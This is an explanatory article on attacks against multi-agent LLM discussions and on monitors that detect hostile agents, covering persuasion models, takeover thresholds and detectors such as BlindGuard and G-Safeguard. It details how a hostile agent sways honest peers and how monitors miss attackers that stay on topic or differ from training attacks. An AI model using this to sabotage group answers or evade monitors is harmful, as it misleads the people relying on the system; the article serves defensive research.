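# The limits of monitoring as a defence for discussions among AI agents, and the defences beyond it

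## How AI agents decide by discussion and where an attacker comes in

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is such a model working on a task under standing instructions, often with access to tools. Several agents can work on the same question. Each gives an answer, reads the others' arguments and revises its answer, and the group then settles on a joint one. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, but "discussion" describes it better because the standard form doesn't assign the agents opposing sides. Developers use it because it tends to make answers more accurate. But it also lets any agent influence all the others, so an attacker who controls one agent can try to make the group fail. The usual protection is a monitor, which reads the agents' messages, scores the messages or their senders for suspicion, and blocks or isolates those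 that score above a threshold.

### The three phases

The standard procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024). Several copies of one language model answer the same question, then compare answers over a few rounds. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides procedures of this type into three phases: Propose, Debate and Decide.

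In the Propose phase, each agent sees the question and its own instructions but nothing from the other agents. It writes out its reasoning and commits to an answer.

In the Debate phase, a coordinating program collects the replies and pastes them into each agent's context, the text a model reads before it writes. Each agent now sees the question, its own earlier reply, the full replies of all the others, and an instruction to give an updated response in light of them. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which no agent starts a new round until every agent has finished the last one, so no agent sees another's revision early.

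In the Decide phase, an aggregation rule turns the agents' final replies into one group answer. Du and colleagues took the majority answer wherever the agents still disagreed. Zhang and colleagues list several alternatives. A separate model can read the replies and pick or compose an answer, or the votes can be weighted by each agent's confidence or past record.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, write the same sequence as three formulas. Without the shared files and tools that their agents can also use, it comes to this, where A stands for an agent, i and j number the agents from 1 to n, and R is the last round:

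```
Propose:  reply_i(0) = A_i(question, instructions_i)
Debate:   reply_i(r) = A_i(question, instructions_i, reply_j(r-1) for every j other than i)
Decide:   group answer = Aggregate(question, reply_1(R), ..., reply_n(R))
```

The formulas also show that agents cannot see each other's instructions. When one agent looks something up, the others normally see only its account of the result, because its reply does not include the raw tool output.

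One of Du and colleagues' examples shows the procedure working well. Two agents had to count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent gave the correct answer, 595, and the other answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the mistaken agent changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

The gain was substantial across many questions. On arithmetic problems, a single agent running GPT-3.5 was right 67% of the time. A majority vote among several agents without discussion reached 75%, and three agents with two rounds of discussion reached about 82%. On grade-school word problems, the corresponding figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. Roughly half of the improvement seems to come from pooling votes and the other half from agents revising their answers after reading one another's, though the margins of error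 are two to five points. The gain from revision depends on agents accepting one another's arguments. Du and colleagues remarked that their models were rather "agreeable", perhaps as a result of training on human feedback, and an agreeable agent can also accept a bad argument.

### Honest, faulty and hostile agents

An honest agent follows the procedure and tries to answer correctly. A faulty agent is an honest agent that gives wrong or unreliable answers because its model is weak, because it miscalculated, or by chance. A hostile agent tries to make the group fail while taking part like any other member.

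Researchers in distributed computing, the study of systems made of many communicating machines, call both faulty and hostile participants Byzantine. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which is about keeping a computer system reliable when a broken component may send conflicting information to different parts of it. The paper presents the problem as a story about generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, while some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". A broken component has no intentions, but the traitor represents the worst case, so a method that withstands traitors also withstands ordinary breakdowns.

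A more practical reason for the shared label is that the other participants cannot tell a faulty agent from a hostile one. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to language models for this reason. An agent that receives a confident derivation of a wrong answer sees only the text, which may read the same whether the sender made a mistake or lied. Lee and colleagues note, however, that a faulty agent can recover during the discussion, since a better argument from a neighbour may correct it, whereas a hostile agent has no such tendency.

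Faulty agents can mislead a group on their own, and a hostile agent exploits the same weakness. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, had three agents running the same model discuss their verdicts with no attacker present. When all three began with the correct verdict, they kept it. When they disagreed at the start, mistaken peers talked the correct agent out of its verdict in 35–40% of cases, and the group ended slightly less accurate than the model on its own (87.0% against 87.8%).

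The attacker can do this without breaking in. Attacks on computer systems usually involve getting past a barrier, by stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw, but the attacker in *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is already a legitimate member and acts only through the channels that every member has. It reads what the others send it, sends messages of its own and declares an answer. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), such an attacker can likewise use only its messages and its vote. It cannot rewrite another agent's instructions, change who is connected to whom, use a different message format or speak out of turn.

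Access controls help little here, because the system permits every action the hostile agent takes. Joining the group may not be hard either. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents from different providers increasingly connect across company boundaries through shared standards such as the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents find and contact one another. A group formed this way may include agents whose instructions no other member has seen.

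An attacker who controls the coordinating program is a different and much worse problem, because the attacker can then write the final answer, however careful the agents are. When Liu and colleagues simulated this case, the group gave a wrong answer to every question it had answered correctly without the attack.

### The hostile vote and the votes it changes

A hostile agent can damage the result by voting for a wrong answer and by persuading honest agents to change their votes. Suppose five agents must decide by majority vote how many minutes there are in a week. The right answer is 10,080. Agents 1 to 4 are honest, and agent 5 is hostile and argues for 10,800.

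| What happens | Votes for 10,080 | Votes for 10,800 | Group answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four honest agents start right; agent 5 persuades nobody | 4 | 1 | Right |
| All four start right; agent 5 persuades one | 3 | 2 | Right |
| All four start right; agent 5 persuades two | 2 | 3 | Wrong |
| Two honest agents make the mistake on their own; agent 5 persuades nobody | 2 | 3 | Wrong |

In the last row, the hostile vote decides the outcome, but only because the honest agents were evenly split. Lamport and colleagues likewise observed that a few traitorous generals can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost equally divided. They found this tolerable because, with opinion so balanced, "neither decision could be called bad". That reasoning doesn't apply to a question with one right answer, but the damage is still limited because a hostile member has only one vote.

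Persuasion removes that limit. In their remark, Lamport and colleagues take each loyal general's opinion as given and ask how to combine the opinions safely. In a discussion, opinions can change, and each honest agent that switches moves a vote from the right answer to the wrong one. Agent 5 therefore turns the right answer's lead of three votes into a deficit of one by persuading just two agents.

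Identifying the attacker afterwards may not correct the result. If the group removes agent 5's vote in the third row, a tie of two against two remains. If agent 5 had persuaded three agents, the wrong answer would still win by three votes to one, with all four votes cast by honest agents. A voting rule can limit the effect of the attacker's own vote, but it counts the votes the attacker changed as sincere. Mathematical models of influence describe how far a single stubborn participant can move the others.

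### How researchers measure the damage

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, with and without an attack. Researchers need both figures because a defence can lower accuracy even in groups with no attacker. It also matters whether they report the accuracy of the group's final answer or the average accuracy of the honest agents.

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in an early paper, *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*. One hostile agent in a discussion of three agents and three rounds lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to almost 40 percentage points on questions of general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. More rounds did not help, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the five models.

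Some later work has found larger effects. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report the same range of 10–40% in *When collaboration fails*, but Ju and colleagues found that a single purpose-built attacker among three honest agents cut the honest agents' accuracy from 69% to 25%. Their score excludes the attacker's own answer, so the entire loss comes from honest agents changing their votes. However, the honest agents ran on a fairly small open model, and one of the three had instructions that made it suggestible.

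Accuracy does not show who changed their answer, and for that there are two more specific measures. The attack success rate is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one under attack. The flip rate, which Nilayam and colleagues introduced, counts questions instead of agents. Take all the questions that every honest agent first answered correctly, and call their number C₀. Let C₁ be the number of these on which every honest agent is still correct at the end. Then:

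flip rate = (C₀ − C₁) / C₀

A question therefore counts as flipped as soon as one honest agent goes wrong. In the second row of the table above, agent 5 persuades one of the four honest agents. The attack success rate on that question is 25% and the question counts as flipped, but the group's answer is still right. The same event can look like a serious failure or no failure, depending on the measure.

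Some flips happen without any attacker. For groups of three agents running Llama-3.1-70B on hard mathematics problems, Nilayam and colleagues found a flip rate of 13.6% when all three were honest and 30.8% when one was hostile. The rate rose even though the attacked group had only two honest agents who could go wrong. With GPT-4.1 on the same problems, the rate hardly changed, from 8.7% to 9.1%.

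Liu and colleagues define "attack success rate" differently, as the share of questions that the group answers correctly without the attack and wrongly with it. When three out of five GPT-4o agents were hostile and worked together, this rate was 28.30%. Yet across the settings they tested, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. Most of the damage seems to have come from the hostile agents' own answers, which is almost the reverse of what Ju and colleagues found. The set-ups differ enough to make both results believable. Liu and colleagues used a stronger model, less specialised attackers and one round of exchange instead of three. In their set-up, a separate model also weighed the replies and made the final decision, which helps to explain how a hostile majority could lose so often.

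Newer models did better still. Under the same attack, the rate fell to 6.90% with GPT-5 and 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra.

The low switching figure may slightly understate how far the honest agents were swayed. In one case Liu and colleagues describe, both honest agents began with the right answer but, after reading what the others wrote, retreated to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous". Neither adopted the wrong answer, but no agent still defended the right one, and the group got the question wrong.

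A monitor's recall is the share of real attacks that it catches. Its false-positive rate is the share of honest messages or honest agents that it wrongly flags. With a lower threshold for suspicion, a monitor catches more attackers but also wrongly flags more honest agents.

Ju and colleagues had a language model read the transcript of each discussion and try to name the hostile member. It succeeded in 58.7% of discussions with an attacker from earlier work, and in 13.0% of those with their own, stronger attacker. In discussions with no attacker, it still accused an innocent agent 20.5% of the time, which is more often than it caught the stronger attacker.

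## How one stubborn participant moves the group

The Friedkin-Johnsen model, published in 1990, describes how people in a group change their opinions as they hear from one another. In an older, simpler model, each member's new opinion was a weighted average of the opinions around it. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an attachment to the member's starting opinion. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) covers both models and notes that simple averaging behaves very differently once some members are stubborn. In March 2026, Abedini and colleagues applied the Friedkin-Johnsen model to language-model agents to calculate how far a single hostile agent can pull a group.

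### The update rule

In the model, each agent has a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible answers, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. After every round, the agent's new belief is a weighted average of three things:

```
new belief = γ × first belief
           + (1 − γ) × α × current belief
           + (1 − γ) × (1 − α) × weighted average of the peers' beliefs
```

The first term is the pull of the agent's initial belief, which it formed in the Propose phase before reading anything from the others. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the agent is attached to that belief. This pull applies in every round.

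The second term is retention of the current belief. A high α (alpha) means that the agent changes its mind slowly.

The third term is the pull of an agent's peers. Each peer counts in proportion to the attention w that the agent gives it, and these values of w add up to 1. In a group of six where every agent attends equally to all the others, w is 0.2 for each of an agent's five peers.

Suppose an agent has γ = 0.25 and α = 2/3, so the three weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The agent first gave the right answer a probability of 90% and now gives it 80%, while its peers give it 40% on average. The agent's new belief is 0.25 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 72.5%.

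Where an agent with some attachment ends up depends on how the weight on its peers compares with the weight on its first belief. This balance gives the agent's susceptibility, ψ (psi):

```
ψ = weight on peers / (weight on peers + weight on first belief)
```

For the agent above, ψ is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Its belief will settle halfway between what it first thought and what its peers now think. More retention makes an agent less susceptible as well as slower, because it reduces the weight on the peers but not the weight on the first belief. With the same γ and no retention, ψ would be 0.75.

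### When honest agents have no attachment

Suppose that γ is zero for every honest agent and that one agent in the group never changes its belief. Abedini and colleagues show that all the honest agents eventually adopt that agent's opinion in full, as long as its influence reaches them directly or through others. This happens even if the stubborn agent is neither competent nor well regarded.

In a small example, five honest agents are certain of the right answer, and a sixth agent is certain of a wrong one and never changes its mind. In each round, every honest agent gives half its weight to its current belief and half to the average of its five peers, four of whom are honest. After one round, its belief in the right answer is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%. Each later round also reduces that belief by a tenth, so it falls to 81% in the second round, below 50% in the seventh and below 1% by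 the fiftieth.

The honest agents can't recover because nothing in the rule refers back to their first answers. Once all of them have slipped a little, they reinforce one another at the new level. Giving the stubborn agent less attention only delays the result. With an attention of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the honest agents take 69 rounds to fall below 50%. Discussions usually last only a few rounds, so real groups may never reach full takeover. If a second agent is just as immovable but holds to the right answer, the others end up somewhere between the two.

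Groups without attachment can go wrong even when no agent is hostile. In simulations in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), opinions were slightly distorted as they passed between agents. Groups with no attachment compounded these distortions into a confident and wrong consensus, while groups with some attachment mostly absorbed them.

### When honest agents keep some attachment

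With some attachment, the honest agents no longer give in completely. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) sets out the general result: if every agent can influence every other, at least indirectly, opinions settle at a fixed weighted average of the starting opinions. The attacker's share is the weight of its own starting opinion in the group's final average. For a fully connected group of N agents, one of them an attacker that never yields, Abedini and colleagues derive this formula, here slightly rearranged:

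```
attacker's share = 1/N + (N − 1)/N × ψw / (1 − ψ(1 − w))
```

The 1/N comes from the attacker's own opinion, which counts in the average like any other. The rest comes from the attacker's influence on the N − 1 honest agents.

With six agents, a susceptibility of 0.5 and equal attention of 0.2, the attacker's direct pull on each honest agent is ψw = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing by 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 raises this to about 0.17. The increase is the attacker's indirect influence through other honest agents that have already moved. The share is therefore 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.31.

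*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports the same relaying in simulated networks, where the agents that amplified a persuader's position had typically shifted towards it first.

If the attacker captures an attention of 0.8, its share rises to about 0.54. Abedini and colleagues speak of a takeover once the share exceeds one half, which happens when

```
w > (N − 2)/N × (1 − ψ)/ψ
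```

For six agents with a susceptibility of 0.5, the threshold is 4/6 × 1, or about 0.67. An attacker would need two thirds of everyone's attention, far more than the 0.2 it gets by default, when attention is split equally. If the agents are more suggestible, with a susceptibility of 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.17 and the default share is enough.

A takeover in this sense can happen without a wrong vote, because the share refers to the average opinion, which includes the attacker's own. Suppose there are two possible answers and the attacker has an attention of 0.8. Honest agents that began certain of the right answer still end up giving it 56%, so the group votes five to one for the right answer despite the takeover. If they began only 70% sure, they end at 39% and all vote wrong. These less confident agents start voting wrong once the attacker's attention passes 0.4, well below the takeover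 threshold. The honest agents' initial confidence can therefore matter as much as the attention the attacker gets.

### The hub and the edge of a star

In a fully connected group, the attacker competes with four honest peers for each agent's attention. In a star layout, by contrast, one hub agent exchanges messages with all the others, and they hear only from the hub. Many practical systems work this way, with one agent coordinating the rest.

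An attacker at the hub has no competition, because each outer agent has only one peer and gives it all its attention. For N agents with susceptibility ψ, the attacker's share is 1/N + (N − 1)/N × ψ, or 0.58 for six agents with a susceptibility of 0.5. That is a takeover, because the threshold for a hub attacker in a group of six is a susceptibility of 0.4.

An attacker at the edge can reach the other outer agents only by first moving the honest hub. If the hub gives all the outer agents equal attention, the attacker moves the hub's belief 12.5% of the way to its own, and the other outer agents' beliefs half as far. Its share is 0.23, of which its own opinion accounts for 0.17. At this susceptibility, no amount of attention from the hub would give an edge attacker a share above one half.

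### The test on language models

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on agents from six model families, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. The agents answered 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request, each with five options, and discussed every question for ten rounds. They argued in ordinary language, without using the equation, and reported their probabilities after each round. The researchers then looked for the values of γ, α and w that best reproduced those probabilities.

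The equation fitted the data closely. R squared, the proportion of the variation in beliefs that the equation accounts for, ranged from 0.851 to 0.982 across models and datasets. When the researchers fitted the equation to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, R squared still ranged from 0.766 to 0.968. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, had the loosest fit in both tests.

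They then measured the attack success rate of one attacker among six agents, using only the questions that every honest agent got right without an attacker. Averaged over all models and settings, the rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in fully connected groups and 0.24 with the attacker at the edge.

These rates happen to be close to the calculated shares of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23, but the rates measure how many honest agents changed their answers, while the shares are fractions of the group's average opinion, calculated for an example susceptibility. The experiment therefore supports only the order of the three positions.

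The rate also varied widely between models. In fully connected groups, it was between 61% and 72% for Ministral-3-14B and between 1% and 28% for GPT-5 mini, depending on the dataset and the honest agents' instructions. Current models may do better still, since GPT-6 Astra groups failed much less often than GPT-4o groups in Liu and colleagues' tests.

An attacker can sway the group even from the weakest position, at the edge. In one such discussion, all five honest agents began with the right tool. The hub switched to the attacker's choice after one round, and the other four followed in the next. All five then kept the wrong tool until the tenth round.

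### What the model leaves out

The equation's most important omission is the quality of the arguments. A correct proof and a confident mistake have the same effect if their senders get the same attention. Yet discussion is useful largely because good arguments tend to win, as in Du and colleagues' gem problem. The equation can describe such a case afterwards, by assigning high attention to the agent that was right, but it could not have predicted which agent that would be.

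*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the first study, found that the fitted values for an agent's attention and attachment change from question to question. Influence went mainly to agents that were confident in their first answer, especially compared with their peers. The most stubborn agents also tended to be the most influential. These experiments had no attacker, but the result is worrying because a hostile agent can express as much confidence as it likes. The groups also reached full agreement more often than the equation predicts. One possible explanation is that the agents have little or no attachment, which would make real groups closer to the case in which a single stubborn agent wins outright.

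The close fit needs some qualification too, because guessing that a belief will stay where it is will usually be nearly right if the belief hardly moves. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, therefore judged the equation only on the changes from one round to the next. R squared was then 0.30–0.37 on the discussions used for fitting and 0.04–0.12 on new discussions of the same questions. The study was small, with three agents and ten medical cases. It also had no attacker, and an attacker who pushes steadily in one direction may well produce more regular changes. Still, the equation seems better at tracking where beliefs are than at predicting how they will change next.

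Some agents also became more confident than the equation allows. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest number that goes into it, so no agent should become more confident than the most confident agent was at the start. In one discussion among Llama-3.1-70B agents, however, belief in the right diagnosis rose from 60% to 93%, above every agent's starting value. Belief exceeded the highest starting value by more than ten percentage points in 77% of the Llama discussions and in about a quarter of those with two other models. Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each agent is drawn to its own hidden belief, which may differ from its first answer. This explanation clearly improved predictions for new discussions only with Llama.

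Other studies also suggest that the model itself draws agents towards particular opinions. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had groups of 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control. The weight of an agent's first opinion never exceeded 0.04. A shared drift towards one opinion, which depended on the model and the topic, explained far more, and including this drift cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found that the consensus depended mostly on the topic and the model's bias, and hardly at all on the starting opinions.

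These findings conflict less with the first study than they seem to. Probine and colleagues assigned the agents their opening opinions, whereas an honest agent answering a factual question forms its own. Its first answer will usually match its underlying model's leaning, so a pull towards one looks the same as a pull towards the other. The difference matters when an agent reaches the right answer against that leaning. The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts that the agent will hold on to its answer, but a pull towards the underlying model's leaning would draw it away even without an attacker.

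### What a defender can change

A defender can influence four things in the formulas: the number of honest agents, who can reach whom, the agents' susceptibility, and the attention that the attacker gets. The first row of the table shows the attacker's share in the example used so far, and each later row shows the share with only the listed change. Every figure for six agents includes 0.17 for the attacker's own opinion, and every figure for twelve includes 0.08.

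| Group | Fully connected | Attacker at the hub | Attacker at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, susceptibility 0.5, attention 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Twelve agents, with equal attention (0.09) | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Susceptibility 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Attention 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

**Adding more honest agents** dilutes the attacker's influence, unless the attacker sits at the hub, where its share never falls below the susceptibility of the others. Abedini and colleagues saw the same pattern when they enlarged groups from four agents to eight. Attack success generally fell, but an attacker at the hub kept much of its advantage. Each additional agent uses more computing time. The calculation assumes that the added agents are honest and that the attacker's portion of attention shrinks as the group grows. If the attacker keeps a fixed portion by being louder or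 more confident than the rest, its pull on each honest agent stays the same however many there are.

**Who can reach whom.** A star is the most dangerous of these layouts if the attacker is the hub and the safest if it isn't. If the attacker's position were random, the measured rates would average 0.31 for a six-agent star, almost the same as the 0.33 for a fully connected group. The star is therefore worth choosing mainly when the defender can ensure the hub is honest. Ju and colleagues also found, across six layouts, that the attacker's position mattered more than the number of links. The attacker had little effect where it could reach only two neighbours, although those groups coordinated poorly even without an attacker. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that changing the layout also changes how many messages the agents exchange. Six fully connected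 agents deliver 30 messages per round and a six-agent star delivers 10, so part of any difference between layouts may come from how much each agent reads.

Less suggestible agents are harder to mislead, but they are also harder to correct, and a stubborn honest agent that happens to be wrong gains influence just as an attacker would. Making agents less suggestible also doesn't always make attacks less successful. In fully connected groups answering common-sense questions, the attack success rate was 2% for GPT-OSS-120B agents instructed to be highly agreeable and 10% for moderately agreeable ones. In a star network with the attacker at the hub, it was 99% for the highly agreeable agents and 15% for the moderately agreeable ones. This is probably because the highly agreeable agents had instructions to shift further when several peers agreed. That favours the honest majority in a fully connected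 group, but an outer agent in a star hears only from the attacker at the hub.

**Giving the attacker less attention** has the fewest side effects if the defender knows whom to ignore, since honest agents can stay open to one another. Trust weights reduce attention by degrees, while a monitor that isolates an agent cuts it to zero. The equation also indicates that, after such a cut, honest agents with some attachment to their first beliefs drift back towards them over the following rounds, so even a late detection can help if the discussion continues. Agents without this attachment stay wherever the attacker has moved them.

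## How monitors look for hostile agents

A monitor usually runs between rounds, after the agents have replied and before the coordinating program passes the replies on. If it catches the attacker in the first round, the honest agents may never read a hostile message. Monitors differ widely in what they look for and what they do when they find it.

### From messages to a decision

Monitors mainly read the text of the messages. Many also record who sent what to whom, as a network with agents as points and channels as links. This helps because a reply that looks odd on its own may make sense given what its sender had just read. Some monitors also track how the network changes over time. GUARDIAN does this, according to *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for catching agent failures.

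Most monitors first pass each reply through a text encoder, a small language model that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the monitor can compare replies by meaning. It then calculates each agent's suspicion score from the vectors. Alternatively, a large language model can read the messages and judge them.

A monitor turns the scores into decisions with a threshold or a quota. A threshold flags every agent whose score is above a set level, so the number of flags varies from one discussion to the next. A quota flags the K agents with the highest scores, however low those scores are.

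The mildest intervention is to alert a person. A monitor can also block a message or cut the flagged agent's links, after which the other agents answer again using only the remaining messages. If it cuts only the outgoing links, an honest agent flagged by mistake can still learn from the others' messages, but they no longer receive its own. If it cuts the links in both directions, that agent has only its earlier answer to work from.

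### BlindGuard: learning from normal discussions

Real attacks are rare and keep changing, so developers seldom have a good set of labelled examples of them. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that avoids this problem by learning only from normal discussions.

BlindGuard takes the vector of each agent's reply, the average vector of its neighbours' replies and the average vector of the whole group's replies. A small neural network combines the three into one representation of the agent. The group average is meant to expose attackers who back one another up, since each may look normal compared with its neighbours but not with the whole group.

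Training the network also requires examples of abnormal agents, so BlindGuard makes artificial ones. It picks some agents at random from normal discussions and adds noise to each one's vector, in a random direction and 80% as large as the vector. The network then learns to place the untouched agents close together and the corrupted ones far from them. In one test, noise only 3% as large as the vector left the monitor performing close to chance, and noise ten times as large as the vector also made it clearly worse.

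During a real discussion, BlindGuard scores each agent by how little it resembles the group:

```
suspicion of agent i = − (average similarity between agent i and every agent in the group)
```

Suppose a group has five honest and three hostile agents. Two agents on the same side have a similarity of 0.9, two on opposite sides have 0.2, and each agent has a similarity of 1 to itself. An honest agent's average similarity is (1 + 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.65, so its suspicion score is −0.65. A hostile agent's average is (1 + 2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.475, so its score is −0.475, which is higher. BlindGuard flags the three agents with the highest scores and cuts their links before the next round.

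The formula does not measure truth or intent, so with five hostile agents and three honest ones, it would single out the honest ones. For the same reason, an honest agent can look suspicious when it is the only one with the right answer.

### How well BlindGuard worked

Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard mainly on groups of GPT-4o-mini agents, connected in chains, trees, stars and random networks. Every discussion had exactly three hostile agents. The attacker had changed their instructions, planted false information in their memory or used their tools to spread harmful commands.

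The study measures detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hostile agent scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. BlindGuard's AUC averaged 79% over the 24 combinations of layout and dataset, ranging from 60% to 94%.

The study doesn't report recall or the false-positive rate, but we can estimate both from the AUC because BlindGuard flags a fixed number of agents. With three attackers and three flags, it wrongly flags one honest agent for every attacker it misses. An AUC of 79% then corresponds to a recall of about 74% and a false-positive rate of about 15%. This estimate assumes that the groups had eight agents and that the AUC comes from the flags, not from the full ranking. The spacing of the published values fits both assumptions.

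The study defines attack success rate as the share of agents that give a wrong or malicious answer, so it includes ordinary mistakes. After three rounds of common-sense questions in a star network, when the attack changed agents' instructions, this rate was 50% without a defence and 22% with BlindGuard. In a random network, the rates were 42% and 30%. BlindGuard adds only about two seconds to a discussion of about half a minute.

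The harm from a monitor's mistakes depends on the agents it protects. When the agents ran on the weaker Qwen3-8B, BlindGuard distinguished attackers from honest agents about as well as before, but the rate in the random network was still 46%, compared with 75% without a defence. The weaker agents were more likely to go along with the attackers that BlindGuard missed.

Much of BlindGuard's ability to detect hostile agents comes from its ready-made text encoder. Miao and colleagues tested this by applying the suspicion formula directly to the encoder's vectors, without the trained network. On common-sense questions with planted memories, this lowered AUC by only one to five points. Under changed instructions, the trained network added 20 points when the agents were connected in a star, but when they were connected at random, the formula did slightly better without it.

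The mistakes that Miao and colleagues examined follow from the formula. On a probability question about homework, BlindGuard could miss hostile agents whose replies stayed on topic and sounded like the rest. It could also flag honest agents that laid out their calculation differently or made an extra assumption. In another case, it wrongly flagged the honest hub of a star. This happened to stop the attack, because the hub could no longer pass on a hostile outer agent's messages, but it also meant that the outer agents received no messages at all.

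### When the quota is wrong

A quota of three suits a test with exactly three attackers, but a defender rarely knows how many there are. In a group of eight with no attackers, a quota of three cuts off three honest agents. With one attacker, it cuts off at least two honest agents, and with five, it leaves at least two attackers connected.

Miao and colleagues tested too small a quota by flagging only two agents when three were hostile. On general-knowledge questions in a star network, the attack success rate was 27%, compared with 20% for the correct quota of three and 39% without a defence. In a random network, the corresponding rates were 34%, 27% and 41%.

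BlindGuard also reports a test on common-sense questions with no attacker. Using the BlindGuard method changed the group's accuracy by at most two percentage points, so cutting off honest agents did little harm. But these groups already answered 90–100% of the questions correctly. The harm would probably be greater on questions where most agents start out wrong and need another agent to correct them.

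A threshold removes the need to choose K. On common-sense questions, it worked about as well as the quota in chains and trees, but worse in the star. There, the attack success rate under changed instructions was 27% with the threshold and 22% with the quota. With planted memories, it was 16% with the threshold and 9% with the quota.

Cutting links also leaves the hostile agents' votes in place. BlindGuard's published procedure combines the final answers of all the agents, including those it has flagged. In a group of eight, three hostile agents would win the vote if two of the five honest agents gave the same wrong answer. A defender can avoid this by leaving flagged agents out of the count, but then each false alarm removes an honest agent's vote.

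### G-Safeguard: learning from labelled attacks

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), BlindGuard's predecessor, is trained on discussions in which the researchers planted the attackers and therefore know who they are. After each round, it builds a network in which each agent is a point. Each point holds a vector of everything the agent has said so far, and each link holds a vector of the messages sent along it. A graph neural network, which works on points and links, then updates each agent's representation using its neighbours and their messages, and outputs the probability that the agent is under attack. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags.

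Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on discussions among GPT-4o-mini agents and tested it on five models, with the same three kinds of attack. Their attack success rate is again the share of agents that behave wrongly or maliciously. For DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions in a star-shaped network, the rate was 25% before any agent had read another's message. Three rounds later, it was 74% without G-Safeguard and 29% with G-Safeguard. The monitor kept the rate close to its starting level, which consists largely of ordinary mistakes.

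After training on groups of eight, it also worked on much larger groups, reducing the rate from 51% to 12% in a group of 65 and from 23% to 2% in a group of 80.

G-Safeguard did not help in every case. When the attack came through tools and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate was higher with the monitor than without it in all four layouts. In the star layout, it was 25% with the monitor and 17% without.

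Wang and colleagues report "recognition accuracy" instead of recall. It was mostly above 75% for planted memories, and above 80% in a test where the agents played different roles. If this means the share of agents the monitor classified correctly, the figures are less impressive than they sound, because a monitor that never flagged an agent would score 62.5% in a group of eight with three attackers.

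The greater weakness is that detection depends on which attacks were in the training data. When Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on changed instructions and tested it on planted memories, its AUC was 60–64%, compared with 94–96% in their main test. BlindGuard scored 73–79% under the same conditions. Labels therefore help a great deal against familiar attacks but much less against new ones.

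### XG-Guard: scoring individual words

When a monitor represents a whole reply as a single vector, it can miss a few suspicious words in a long, otherwise harmless text. The vector also doesn't show a human reviewer why the monitor raised a flag. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with XG-Guard, which scores individual words as well as whole replies.

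XG-Guard first averages the representations of all the agents to get the theme of the discussion. The reply score is the distance between an agent's whole reply and the theme, and the word score is the average distance of its words. After putting both on the same scale, XG-Guard combines them:

```
suspicion = reply score + c × word score
```

The factor c is the covariance of the two scores. It is positive when they tend to rise and fall together and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions, in which case XG-Guard reverses the word scores. When a simple average of the two scores was used instead, AUC on tool attacks fell from about 99% to 47–48%, which is no better than guessing. Without any word scores, it was 91%.

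Like BlindGuard, XG-Guard needs no examples of attacks. It learns to place each agent close to the theme of its own discussion and far from the theme of another discussion chosen at random.

XG-Guard also uses the word scores to explain its decisions. In the published examples, it highlighted phrases in which an agent pressed others to accept a claim or asked for personal details. It sometimes highlighted punctuation, because the encoder mixes the meaning of nearby words into the punctuation marks. The highlighting shows only which words are far from the theme, so a reviewer still has to judge whether they are false or hostile.

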